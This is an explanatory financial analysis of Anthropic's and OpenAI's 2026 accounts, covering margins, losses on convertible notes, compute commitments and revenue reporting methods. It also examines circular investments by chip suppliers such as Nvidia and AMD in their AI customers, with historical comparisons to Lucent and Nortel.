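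Anthropic's cash flow looks better than its profit. Operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $6.6 billion over nine months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company is profitable and points out that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it has used only about $10 billion. This is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic survives by spending investors' money. But operating cash flow excludes capital expenditure and, under US accounting rules, some payments on leased equipment, and Anthropic has signed very large leases that have not yet begun.

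### How a rising valuation produced an $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of 2026 was $693 million, but its net loss was $80.7 billion. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. A small example shows how they create a loss:

1. Investors lend a company $100 million. In return they get notes that they can convert into one million shares, worth $100 each at the time.
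2. The company records a debt of $100 million.
3. A year later, new investors pay $300 a share, so the noteholders could convert their notes into shares worth $300 million.
4. The company reports the notes at their current value, so it raises the recorded debt to $300 million.
5. Its debts have grown by $200 million and its assets have not, so it reports a loss of $200 million. No money has left the company.
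6. When the noteholders convert, the company issues one million new shares and the debt disappears.

The loss reflects a cost to the company's other shareholders. The company sold shares for $100 that were soon worth $300, so the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company than if it had waited to sell. The loss doesn't show whether customers cover the cost of the service, and the company would have reported a gain if the share price had fallen.

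Anthropic's charges for changes in the value of its notes and similar instruments came to $72.4 billion, according to Parekh. Agreements to sell notes added $8.8 billion. Together with the operating loss, these charges slightly exceed the net loss, so other items must have reduced the loss by about $1.1 billion. The same kind of charge accounted for $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter, as Anthropic approached a share offering that valued it at up to $1.4 trillion (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted already, and these charges end once the conversion is complete.

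### What the 85% margin leaves out

When the filing appeared, Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* highlighted a much more flattering figure, the 85% margin. This matches the margin on serving customers in the first half of the year. Kahn reports that serving them cost $2.4 billion, or 15% of the $16.3 billion in revenue. A company with an 85% margin can still lose money because that margin leaves out its other costs.

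| First half of 2026 | Cost, $ billion | Left over, $ billion | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | | 16.3 | 100% |
| Serving customers | 2.4 | 13.9 | 85% |
| Research and development, including training | 9.7 | 4.2 | 26% |
| Sales, administration and everything else | 4.9 | −0.7 | −4% |

The $9.7 billion probably covers all research costs, including researchers' pay. Kahn describes it as spending on computing and infrastructure for research, but Anthropic's total computing bill for the half-year was only $8.9 billion. At least $6.5 billion of that bill, or 73%, is not counted in the cost of serving customers and so does not reduce the 85% margin.

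When Anthropic sells through cloud companies, it counts their cut as an expense. If it books that cut as a sales expense rather than a serving cost, the 85% margin excludes it too.

A developer could stop training new models and keep earning its 85% margin if customers kept using the old ones, but the evidence from 2026 suggests that many would not. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that compared less well with those of OpenAI and other rivals. If a few months of relative weakness can slow sales that much, training is closer to a running cost than to an investment like building a factory, and the operating margin is the better measure of the business as it stands.

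The serving margin is still useful because it means extra customers help pay for training. It also gives rivals room to undercut Anthropic, and Parekh expects OpenAI to consider Anthropic's published margin when setting its prices.

### Commitments against revenue

The reported total of Anthropic's compute commitments rose from $518 billion to $895 billion between September and November 2026. Only part of the increase came from new contracts, because the totals cover different things.

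| Reported total | Where it comes from | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $518 billion | A draft of the filing that Reuters reviewed in September | Minimum spending with six partners over a decade |
| About $800 billion | Commentators' sums from the October filing, which left the company's own total blank | Cloud contracts and chip leases, with more suppliers |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total, in the November amendment | All purchase commitments and leases, including leases that have not started and deals signed after September |

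Kahn's sum from the October filing was lower, at up to $750 billion, of which at least $475 billion was for cloud computing and the rest for leasing chips. A later amendment raised Anthropic's own total slightly, to $900.9 billion.

According to Dina, Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of the $518 billion or would have to pay it however little it used. The easiest large contract to leave was with Elon Musk's xAI, for up to $84.5 billion of capacity through 2029, most of which Anthropic could cancel. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the newer $895.4 billion total is in arrangements that Anthropic can terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met. The remaining $680 billion or so, about 76%, is firmer. The total excludes contracts with no fixed price, which Anthropic expects to cost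 another $150 billion to $175 billion.

The payments run until 2045, and only $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion, so if sales stopped growing, these payments alone would exceed its revenue for the year.

Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue over those twelve months to keep computing costs at 58% of revenue, their share in the third quarter. Revenue would reach that level if it grew by about 24% each quarter, roughly half the latest quarterly growth rate. These figures are approximate because they count each payment as a cost of the year in which it falls due.

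Anthropic's commitments are harder to meet after the first twelve months, when they average about $116 billion a year, out of a total of $447.5 billion through 2030. At the same ratio, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its third-quarter pace. If growth disappoints, it has some protection from its cash, short-term investments and available credit, which Nolan reports totalled $146.6 billion in September, about twice the first year's commitments. A crisis over these bills is therefore more likely towards the end of the decade than in 2027.

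Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than it sold in that quarter. Usage-based sales, which many customers can cut with little or no notice, made up 79% of revenue over nine months. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending.

So far, customers have chosen to buy more. According to Rijo, Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Around 250 customers each spent more than $10 million over twelve months. These figures are good evidence of demand, but they come from a period of rapid growth, so they cannot show how fast the same customers would cut back in a recession, or if a rival offered a better model at half the price.

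### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI confidentially filed for a share offering in June 2026 and then postponed it, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks.

| OpenAI figure | Amount | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 revenue | $13.07 billion | Audited, then leaked |
| 2025 operating loss | $20.92 billion | Audited, then leaked |
| 2025 net loss | $60.4 billion | Audited, then leaked |
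| 2025 cash use | $8.5 billion | Press report |
| Second-quarter 2026 revenue and adjusted operating loss | $6.7 billion and $10.1 billion | Press reports, partly from investor documents |
| Third-quarter 2026 revenue and adjusted operating loss | $10.0 billion and $10.9 billion | Press reports of figures given to investors |
| Third-quarter staff pay in shares | $2.6 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Advertising revenue, at a yearly rate | $1 billion | Announced in August 2026 |
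| Cash use, 2026 to 2030 | About $278 billion | Internal projection, from a press report |

According to Cape Fear Advisors, the writer Ed Zitron made the 2025 accounts public and the Financial Times verified them. Dina (2026) reports the quarterly results in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Landymore (2026) gives the advertising figure in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, and Blake (2026) gives both cash figures in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, citing the Financial Times.

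Even a company's own early figures can change. Anthropic's preliminary third-quarter results included an adjusted margin of 11%, according to Mowshowitz, but the figure in its filing a few weeks later was 15%.

OpenAI's adjusted loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third, but it grew in dollars. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion and adjusted costs by $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each additional dollar of revenue. The adjusted figures exclude stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it raises the third-quarter loss to about $13.5 billion.

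金融界 also warns against reading an operating loss as cash spent. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 but used $8.5 billion of cash. Its projected cash use for 2026 to 2030 averages about $56 billion a year, more than six times the 2025 figure, so OpenAI expects to depend on outside funding for years.

No public document lists OpenAI's compute commitments as Anthropic's filing does, but its suppliers' backlogs allow a rough estimate. If OpenAI still made up 45% of Microsoft's backlog and 54% of Oracle's, as in early 2026, its commitments to the two companies would total about $660 billion. That is about 13 times its annualised revenue, similar to Anthropic's ratio, and excludes its contracts with Amazon and others. OpenAI is in a weaker position than Anthropic because its commitments are similar relative to revenue and it is still losing more than a dollar for each dollar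 of sales.

### Why published revenue figures disagree

AI developers often announce run-rate revenue, also called annualised revenue, which is the sales of a short recent period scaled up to a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* notes that the method typically uses a single month, and that critics call it imprecise or misleading. This method put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of September, while multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion. The higher figure is plausible if sales grew quickly during the quarter, but OpenAI has not yet had $50 billion in sales in a year.

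A run rate can still underestimate future revenue. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* gives Anthropic's run rate as $9 billion at the end of 2025, about twice the company's recorded revenue for that year. Anthropic then took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A forecast based on run rate is too high when spending drops, which is a particular risk for companies that charge by usage.

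AI developers also differ in how they record sales made through cloud companies. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, describes a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic can report the sale gross, recording the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI reports some such sales net, recording only its own share as revenue. Accounting rules permit both methods, depending on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service.

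Suppose a customer pays $100 for a developer's model through a provider that keeps $20, and the model costs $30 to run. The developer makes $50, which is a 50% margin if it reports the full $100 as revenue (gross) and 62.5% if it reports only the $80 it receives (net). Gross reporting therefore makes sales look larger and margins thinner.

OpenAI's two reported run rates, $70 billion and $50 billion, differ because they use different methods. Applying the ratio between them to the third quarter would raise OpenAI's revenue from $10 billion to about $14 billion, much closer to Anthropic's $17 billion. The adjusted loss would still be $10.9 billion, or 78% of the higher revenue figure.

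### Do investors pay customers' bills?

Some critics argue that AI sales are high because investors subsidise them, and that sales would shrink if the subsidy ended. They say that developers sell below cost, that flat monthly fees let heavy users use more than they pay for, and that many customers are start-ups spending their own investors' money.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers together paid nearly seven times what it cost to serve them. When training and staff are included, its costs exceeded its revenue. Operating losses over nine months came to about 4% of revenue, so a small rise in average prices would have closed the gap if no customers had left.

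The claim is much more plausible for OpenAI. Its investors covered more than half of its adjusted costs in the third quarter, and to break even it would have had to more than double its prices without losing customers. Dina cites a Bloomberg report that "aggressive price cuts" helped its revenue recover. All of OpenAI's $50 billion run rate could therefore depend to some degree on investors. But a company that charges enough to cover the cost of running its models can still lose money by training expensive new ones. The reported results for 2026 do not separate these two costs or show how much OpenAI spends on people who use its products for free. With that breakdown, outsiders could tell whether more customers would reduce OpenAI's losses or add to them.

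**Flat-fee subscriptions.** A subscriber who pays $200 a month might use computing that would cost $500 at usage-based prices. Those prices include the developer's margin, so the $300 difference does not measure a loss to the developer, although critics sometimes treat it as a subsidy. If serving costs 15% of the usage-based price, the developer spends $75 to serve this subscriber and would lose money on serving only if the subscriber's use exceeded about $1,330 at usage-based prices.

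Anthropic's accounts allow a stricter test that does not depend on this average. In the first half of 2026, subscriptions brought in about $3.2 billion, while serving all paying customers cost $2.4 billion. Subscription fees would have covered that cost even if subscribers had caused all of it. Some heavy users may still cost more than they pay, with lighter users making up the difference.

Anthropic's subscriptions brought in about $3.7 billion in the third quarter, or $15 billion at an annual rate, so this claim could cover at most that much of its revenue. At OpenAI, businesses now supply more than half of sales, and consumers account for less than $25 billion a year. A proper test would need each plan's revenue and serving costs, and the heaviest subscribers' share of use.

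Some of AI developers' revenue surely comes from start-ups spending investors' money, but the amount is unknown. According to Dina, two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $1.1 billion, and Reuters did not name them. In the third quarter of 2026, the five largest customers paid at an annual rate of about $14 billion. If all five were venture-funded, a funding drought would put all of that revenue at risk, along with revenue from smaller start-ups.

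However, only part of a start-up's spending depends on its investors. If a coding start-up takes in $60 from its users and spends $100 on access to Anthropic's models, investors supply the other $40. If the investors stopped paying, the start-up might raise its prices, switch to a cheaper model or close. If it closed, Anthropic would lose the whole $100 at first, but some of the users might buy from Anthropic directly.

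Anthropic's usage-based sales run at about $53 billion a year. If start-ups account for a third of those sales and cover half of their model bills with revenue from their own customers, investors would be supplying the other half, about $9 billion a year, or 13% of Anthropic's total revenue. Both assumptions are guesses. Replacing them with actual figures would require a breakdown of Anthropic's revenue by how its customers fund themselves, along with the start-ups' own sales and model bills.

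## When suppliers invest in their own customers

A start-up that buys AI models with venture capital is spending money from investors who want only a return. Some of the largest AI companies also raise money from their own suppliers. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI, which runs its models on Nvidia's chips. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. In these circular investments, a supplier funds its customer, and some of the money returns to the supplier as sales.

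Such sales can be sound, but they are weaker evidence of demand than sales to customers who pay with their own money.

### Six forms of support

| Form | What the supplier does | What it can lose if the customer fails | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equity purchase | Buys shares in the customer | Everything it paid for the shares | Nvidia and OpenAI |
| Loan | Lends the customer money, or lets it pay later | The unpaid balance, minus whatever it recovers | Lucent and young telephone companies around 2000 |
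| Guarantee | Promises to pay the customer's rent or debt if the customer can't | Up to the guaranteed amount | Nvidia and OpenAI's planned data centre in Ohio |
| Cloud credits | Lets the customer use computing without paying cash, sometimes in return for shares | The cost of running the servers, and any rent that others would have paid | Cloud providers' schemes for start-ups |
| Promise to rent unused capacity | Agrees to rent computing that the customer can't rent to anyone else | The rent, for computing it may not need | Nvidia and CoreWeave |
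| Shares given to the customer | Hands over its own shares as the customer buys | Future sales; its shareholders have also given up part of the company | AMD and OpenAI |

A supplier pays cash up front when it buys a customer's shares or lends it money. A guarantee costs the supplier nothing unless the customer defaults, so a total that adds guarantees to share purchases mixes money already spent with money the supplier may never have to pay.

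*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund (IMF) review of 14 circular transactions since 2023. The transactions involved about $300 billion of equity investments and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. The funding covers about two-thirds of the commitments, so even if the customers spent all of it with their suppliers, they would still have to find about $450 billion elsewhere.

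### Exchanging chips for shares

Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends the $10 billion on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker then has its $10 billion back, so in substance it has exchanged chips that cost it $2.5 billion to make for shares in the developer.

The supplier records a sale of $10 billion and a gross profit of $7.5 billion as soon as it delivers the chips. Whether it has really made money depends on the value of its shares in the customer.

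| Eventual value of the shares | Gross profit on the chips | Gain or loss on the shares | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion | $7.5 billion | +$10 billion | +$17.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $7.5 billion | 0 | +$7.5 billion |
| $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion | −$7.5 billion | 0 |
| Nothing | $7.5 billion | −$10 billion | −$2.5 billion |

Because the chip maker's gross margin is 75%, about the same as Nvidia's, the shares can lose three-quarters of their value before it is worse off than if it had never made the deal. A supplier with a 30% margin would start losing money once the shares had fallen by 30%. The chip maker reports any loss on the shares under investment results, below operating profit, so the $7.5 billion still counts as profit from ordinary business.

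The calculation assumes that the chips had no other buyer. If another company would have paid $10 billion in cash for them, the chip maker gave up $10 billion to get the shares, and if the shares became worthless it would be $10 billion worse off than if it had sold to that company. The deal therefore costs a supplier least when its chips would otherwise go unsold, which is also when the sale is the weakest evidence of demand.

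### What counts as revenue

Under US accounting rules, a company that pays a customer must normally subtract the payment from its revenue. A chip maker that sells $10 billion of chips and gives a $1 billion rebate has revenue of $9 billion. The company does not subtract the payment if the customer provides something distinct in return that is worth what the company paid. If the chip maker spends the $1 billion on shares in the customer at fair value, it has bought a separate asset, and its revenue stays at $10 billion. If the shares are worth only $600 million, the chip maker must subtract the other $400 million from revenue.

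The same exception covers a chip maker that rents computing from one of its customers, as long as it pays a market price and wants the computing.

A supplier can pay a customer in its own shares, as AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, did to win a large order from OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI agreed to install AMD chips that use six gigawatts of power, and AMD gave it warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at a fixed price of one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it installs the chips, starting with the first gigawatt, which the companies planned for the second half of 2026. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

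The simplified comparison below shows how the two methods affect the accounts. Each supplier sells $10 billion of chips, which cost $2.5 billion to make, and gives the customer $3 billion of support.

| | Supplier gives the customer $3 billion of its own shares | Supplier buys $3 billion of the customer's shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $7 billion | $10 billion |
| Gross profit | $4.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
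| Stake in the customer | None | $3 billion |
| Later loss if the customer fails | None on these sales | $3 billion |
| Profit after that loss | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

If the customer fails, both suppliers end up with the same total profit. The one that gave away its shares recognised the cost at the time of the sale, while the other reported higher revenue first and a loss later. This difference matters when comparing AMD's sales growth with Nvidia's. AMD's method is also safer for AMD in a slump, because OpenAI stops earning warrants if it stops installing chips, whereas Nvidia has already paid for its OpenAI shares.

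The rules have two weak spots when many of the investors are also suppliers. One is fair value, because a share in a private company has no daily market price and accountants look instead at what other investors paid in the same funding round. OpenAI said that $80 billion of the $110 billion it announced in February 2026 would come from Nvidia and Amazon, which both sell it computing. The other $30 billion came from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that was already a large shareholder. Few of the investors who set the price were disinterested, though it may still have been fair.

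The second weak spot is the rule that a company can record a sale as revenue only if the customer will probably pay. A supplier's investment in the customer makes payment more likely, so it can help the sale qualify.

### What suppliers announced and what they signed

Most of the table's figures come from the companies' own statements and filings. The largest, $600 billion, comes from a press report about talks.

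| Supplier and customer | Largest amount announced or reported | What became firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia and OpenAI: shares | $100 billion | $30 billion, agreed in February 2026 |
| Nvidia and OpenAI: guarantees and chip financing | $600 billion | Guarantees of up to $105 billion, signed in August 2026; no payments by 25 October |
| AMD and OpenAI: AMD's shares | 160 million shares | OpenAI earns them only as it installs chips |
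| Nvidia and Anthropic: shares | $10 billion | Anthropic received part in February 2026 or earlier |
| Microsoft and Anthropic: shares | $5 billion | Anthropic received part in February 2026 or earlier |
| Amazon and Anthropic: shares and convertible notes | $33 billion | About $13 billion by April 2026; the rest depends on conditions |
| Google and Anthropic: shares and convertible notes | About $43 billion | About $13 billion by April 2026; the rest depends on conditions |
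| Nvidia and CoreWeave: shares | $2 billion | Bought in January 2026 |
| Nvidia and CoreWeave: unused capacity | $6.3 billion | Signed in September 2025; the cost depends on how much capacity others rent |

The gap between announced and contracted investment is widest for Nvidia and OpenAI. In September 2025 Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill new data centres with millions of Nvidia's chips, according to a Bloomberg article that Smith quotes. The plan was a letter of intent, and five months later Nvidia committed less than a third of that sum.

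The guarantee also turned out to be smaller than first reported. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for a ten-gigawatt campus in Ohio, plus $350 billion of financing for the chips. The signed guarantee was $105 billion, about half a trillion dollars less than the combined total, according to *Is there an AI bubble?*, Francis's map of circular AI deals. Anyone who judged the scale of circular investment from the headlines would have overestimated it several times over.

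Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to US regulators, sets out the terms. SB Energy, a developer of power projects and data centres, will build the site in nine phases and lease it to OpenAI. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia pays defined portions of the rent and the power bill, up to the cap. The guarantee for each phase generally takes effect when that phase's lease begins, and Nvidia expects the first phase between early 2028 and early 2029. The guaranteed amount then shrinks over a 20-year lease, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In exchange, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions.

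Nvidia is in effect lending OpenAI its credit rating in return for a site tied to Nvidia's equipment. The guarantees cover 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang estimated in 2025 that the company sells about $35 billion of equipment for each gigawatt. At that rate, the site would bring in about $150 billion in sales and $110 billion in gross profit. If OpenAI defaulted at the worst possible moment, Nvidia would have to pay the full $105 billion, which would cancel nearly all of that profit. A smaller loss is more likely, because the guarantees grow phase by phase and SB Energy could look for another tenant. Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts, which it can decline if OpenAI's business looks weak by then.

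Anthropic has more suppliers among its investors than OpenAI does, but depends less on their money. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia said they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic between them, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips. Amazon and Google had invested years earlier, and both announced much larger investments in April 2026. But Anthropic has spent little of the money it has raised, so most of what its suppliers invested, or an equal amount of other money, is still in the bank. It has paid most of its recent computing bills with revenue from customers.

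OpenAI is closer to the textbook case of circular investment. It still relies on investors to fund much of its spending, and suppliers promised most of the money in its February round. Much of what OpenAI now spends with Nvidia's customers and Amazon could plausibly be money that Nvidia and Amazon invested.

### Renting back unused chips

Nvidia often supports neoclouds by promising to rent computing capacity from them. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia agreed to buy $6.3 billion of cloud services from CoreWeave. CoreWeave specifies that, until April 2032, Nvidia must buy capacity that CoreWeave has not sold to other customers.

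Nvidia has since signed more deals of this type, which it calls AI cloud agreements. They work as follows, according to Nvidia:

1. A neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia commits to renting computing from it.
2. The neocloud can take capacity back at any time and rent it to someone else at a better price.
3. Nvidia's commitment falls as others use the capacity, or as Nvidia uses it for its own research.
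4. If the deal meets certain conditions, Nvidia also gets a share of what the neocloud earns from other customers.

Suppose a neocloud has 10,000 chips under such an agreement and other customers rent 7,000 of them. Nvidia pays for the remaining 3,000. In a boom, the other customers rent all 10,000, and Nvidia pays nothing and may collect a share of the revenue. In a slump, they might rent only 4,000, and Nvidia would have to pay for the other 6,000, which it probably doesn't need.

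These commitments stood at $36 billion in July 2026, with the first $6 billion due in the fiscal year that starts in early 2027. Nvidia had also signed data centre leases worth $20 billion, which it expects to pass on to other companies. Separately, it plans to spend $29 billion on cloud services for its own research. This is an ordinary purchase, although some of the sellers may also be Nvidia's customers.

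CoreWeave has a similar link to OpenAI. According to the Bloomberg article, CoreWeave gave OpenAI $350 million of its shares before it went public, and OpenAI has agreed to rent up to $22.4 billion of computing from CoreWeave. Nvidia owns shares in both companies, CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips, and OpenAI rents those chips from CoreWeave.

### How much of its sales Nvidia could have paid for

The clearest measure of Nvidia's circular investment is the cash it spent on shares divided by its revenue in the same period. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, reports that the nine-month total was nearly twelve times as high as a year earlier and almost matched what Nvidia spent on buying back its own shares. The table combines that total with the half-year figures from Nvidia's filing and Nvidia's latest reported revenue.

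| Period in 2026 | Cash spent on shares, $ billion | Revenue, $ billion | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six months to 26 July | 42.4 | 177.8 | 24% |
| Three months to 25 October | 15.7 | 115.8 | 14% |
| Nine months | 58.1 | 293.6 | 20% |

If every dollar Nvidia invested had gone to a customer who immediately spent it on Nvidia's products, those investments would have paid for a fifth of its sales. The same calculation for the first half of the previous year gives 1%.

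Francis instead compares the $99 billion of shares on Nvidia's books in July with the $96.2 billion of revenue it took in that quarter, which makes the investments look larger than the sales. But the $99 billion is a market value that includes shares Nvidia bought in earlier periods and tens of billions of dollars of price gains. Customers never received those gains, so they could not have spent them on chips.

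Even the 20% overstates how much of Nvidia's own cash came back, because some of its investments are in companies that buy few or no chips. An AI developer also spends some of its funding on staff, and the cloud provider it rents from spends some of the rent on buildings and electricity. If a developer spent all its funding on computing, in the proportions from the insurance company's example, two-thirds of the money would reach Nvidia and the share would fall to about 13%. Anthropic's unspent cash would lower it further.

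Nvidia also extends trade credit to its customers, who in July owed it $63.1 billion for equipment already delivered, $24.6 billion more than in January. Nvidia says payment is generally due shortly after delivery, but that it has given some customers with strong credit ratings 90 days to a year to pay for equipment for large data centres. Adding the whole $24.6 billion increase to the share purchases would raise the half-year figure from 24% to 38%, but would overstate Nvidia's financing of its customers, because unpaid bills normally grow with sales and customers also paid Nvidia $15.6 billion in advance during the same six months.

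Borrowing matters more, because a company that has just sold shares to Nvidia, or has Nvidia's guarantee, can borrow from others more easily. In the deals that the IMF reviewed, each dollar of equity came with about $2.17 of debt. If Nvidia's $58.1 billion attracted debt in the same proportion, the combined funding would be about $184 billion, or 63% of its nine-month revenue. This is only an illustration, because the IMF's deals involve other suppliers and will bring in revenue over many years. But it suggests that if Nvidia ended its support, it could lose much more in sales than the cash it had put in.

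All these figures show what the money could have paid for. Without Nvidia, other investors might have bought the same shares, and the customers would then have bought the same chips.

### Are the sums small, and is demand ahead of supply?

Huang rejects the word "circular". Francis quotes him arguing at a September 2026 conference that Nvidia puts in "a little bit of money" and gets a lot back. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reports that he also gave a strategic reason for the investments, the importance of having all the top AI models run on Nvidia's chips. This argument usually comes with the claim that Nvidia can sell everything it makes, so it has no need to finance demand for its products.

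A fifth of revenue is more than a little, although the share was lower in the latest quarter, at 14%. The claim about demand has better support. Nvidia's stock of finished goods fell from $8.8 billion to $6.9 billion between January and July 2026 while its sales rose quickly, so unsold chips were not piling up. Its gross margin has also stayed near 75%, whereas a company struggling to find buyers would normally have to cut prices. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that Nvidia expects a margin of 71% to 72% in the next quarter. That is lower, but it hardly suggests weak demand.

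The argument is strongest for the hyperscalers, which have large incomes from older businesses. They and similar companies bought $60.1 billion of data centre products from Nvidia in the latest quarter, about half of its total revenue. Nvidia's other data centre customers, including neoclouds, industrial companies and ordinary businesses, bought $47.5 billion. Sales to these customers rose by 195% in a year, compared with about 70% for hyperscalers.

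Over nine months, Nvidia's equity investments equalled 48% of its sales to neoclouds and other businesses. This doesn't mean Nvidia funded half of those sales, because much of the money went to AI developers that rent from hyperscalers. But sales are growing fastest to the customers most likely to need outside money, and Nvidia's investments are large compared with what those customers spend.

A shortage also doesn't show where buyers got their money. If suppliers and lenders fund a developer generously, it will order more computing, and the queue for chips will lengthen. In August, Nvidia (2026) cited the growing number of AI labs as evidence that demand was accelerating, and said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout". The broader customer base is an improvement, but it is less reassuring if Nvidia owns shares in several of the new labs as well as the original one.

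The exclusivity clause in the Ohio guarantee suggests that Nvidia is at least partly trying to keep OpenAI from buying chips from competitors such as AMD and Broadcom. OpenAI needs the computing power in any case, so on this reading the guarantee affects which chips it buys more than how many. But OpenAI could not easily have leased a site of that size on its own credit, so the guarantee probably also increases how many it buys.

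### Lucent and Nortel

The usual precedent is the telephone equipment industry around 2000. According to Francis, Lucent, Nortel and Motorola lent customers the money to buy their equipment, booked the sales as revenue and then wrote off the loans. The customers included many young companies that built networks faster than they found subscribers. Lucent agreed to lend one of them, Winstar, up to $2 billion. When Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, it owed Lucent about $700 million.

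The table compares what each supplier had promised its customers with the supplier's annual sales. The Lucent and Nortel figures are approximate, and Lucent's sales exclude businesses that it later spun off. Nvidia's promises are the $118 billion ceiling on its guarantees in October 2026 plus the $36 billion of AI cloud agreements. Its annual sales are scaled up from the nine-month figure.

| Supplier | Promises to customers, $ billion | Annual sales, $ billion | Promises as a share of sales | Sales two years later, $ billion |
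| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lucent, 2000 | 8.1 | 29 | 28% | 12 |
| Nortel, 2000 | 3 | 30 | 10% | 11 |
| Nvidia, 2026 | 154 | 392 | 39% | |

By this measure, Nvidia has promised its customers more than Lucent did. But Lucent mostly promised loans that customers could draw on immediately. Nvidia's commitments run for up to 20 years, and most have yet to take effect and may never require any cash. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) confirms that Nvidia had paid nothing on the guarantees by that date. Nvidia is also far more profitable than Lucent ever was.

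When Nvidia has invested cash in its customers, it has mostly bought shares. A company that misses a loan payment can end up in bankruptcy within weeks, but it owes shareholders no fixed payments. Share purchases are therefore less likely than loans to bankrupt a customer. If the customer fails anyway, the supplier recovers less as a shareholder than it would as a lender, because lenders are repaid first.

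Nortel had promised its customers much less in loans than Lucent had, relative to its size, but its sales fell at least as far. The suppliers' own loans therefore can't have been the main cause of the collapse. Their customers had raised far more from bond investors and the stock market, and stopped ordering when that money ran out. Nvidia's sales could fall the same way even if it had never invested in a customer, so the share of its sales that depends on any outside funding matters more than the share that Nvidia funds itself.

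### Wrong-way risk

In a slump, a supplier that has invested in its customers loses money on those investments at the same time as it loses sales. Banks use the term wrong-way risk when a claim on a customer loses value just as business with that customer falls.

Suppose a supplier has a 10% chance each year of losing $10 billion on its stake in a customer, and a 10% chance of losing $7.5 billion of gross profit because the customer stops buying. If the two losses are unrelated, both happen in the same year 1% of the time. If the customer's failure causes both, they happen together 10% of the time. The average loss is $1.75 billion a year in either case, but a $17.5 billion loss in a single year is ten times as likely in the second.

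The IMF applied this idea to AI in October 2026. Vamvakidis and Wu argue that if the companies receiving the investments came under stress, their suppliers' revenue forecasts and the value of the investments would fall, which would weaken the debt built up in the deals. Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, reports that Wu called this a "triple whammy". A supplier's shares, a developer's shares and a data centre's bonds all depend on the same customers paying for AI, so an investor who owns all three may be less diversified than they think.

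The IMF argues that the financial links between suppliers and their customers would make a correction worse, but not that they make one more likely. If AI developers' revenue keeps growing, the same links amplify the gains, as they did for Nvidia in the first half of 2026.

Osmonbekov quotes an analyst who calls Nvidia "double exposed" for this reason. Nvidia would also struggle to sell its stakes quickly. Of the $99 billion it held in July, about $51 billion was in private companies and infrastructure financiers, and another $37 billion was in shares of listed companies that it was temporarily restricted from selling. It could have sold only about 11% freely. Its promises to rent unused chips are wrong-way risk by design, because they cost Nvidia the most when demand for chips is lowest.

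Nvidia could probably absorb all this. Its net income was $65.3 billion in the latest quarter, so losing its entire portfolio would cost about one and a half quarters' profit at that rate. A slump that wiped out the portfolio would also reduce profit, but if revenue halved and Nvidia kept its current margin and expenses, it would still make about $34 billion of operating profit a quarter.

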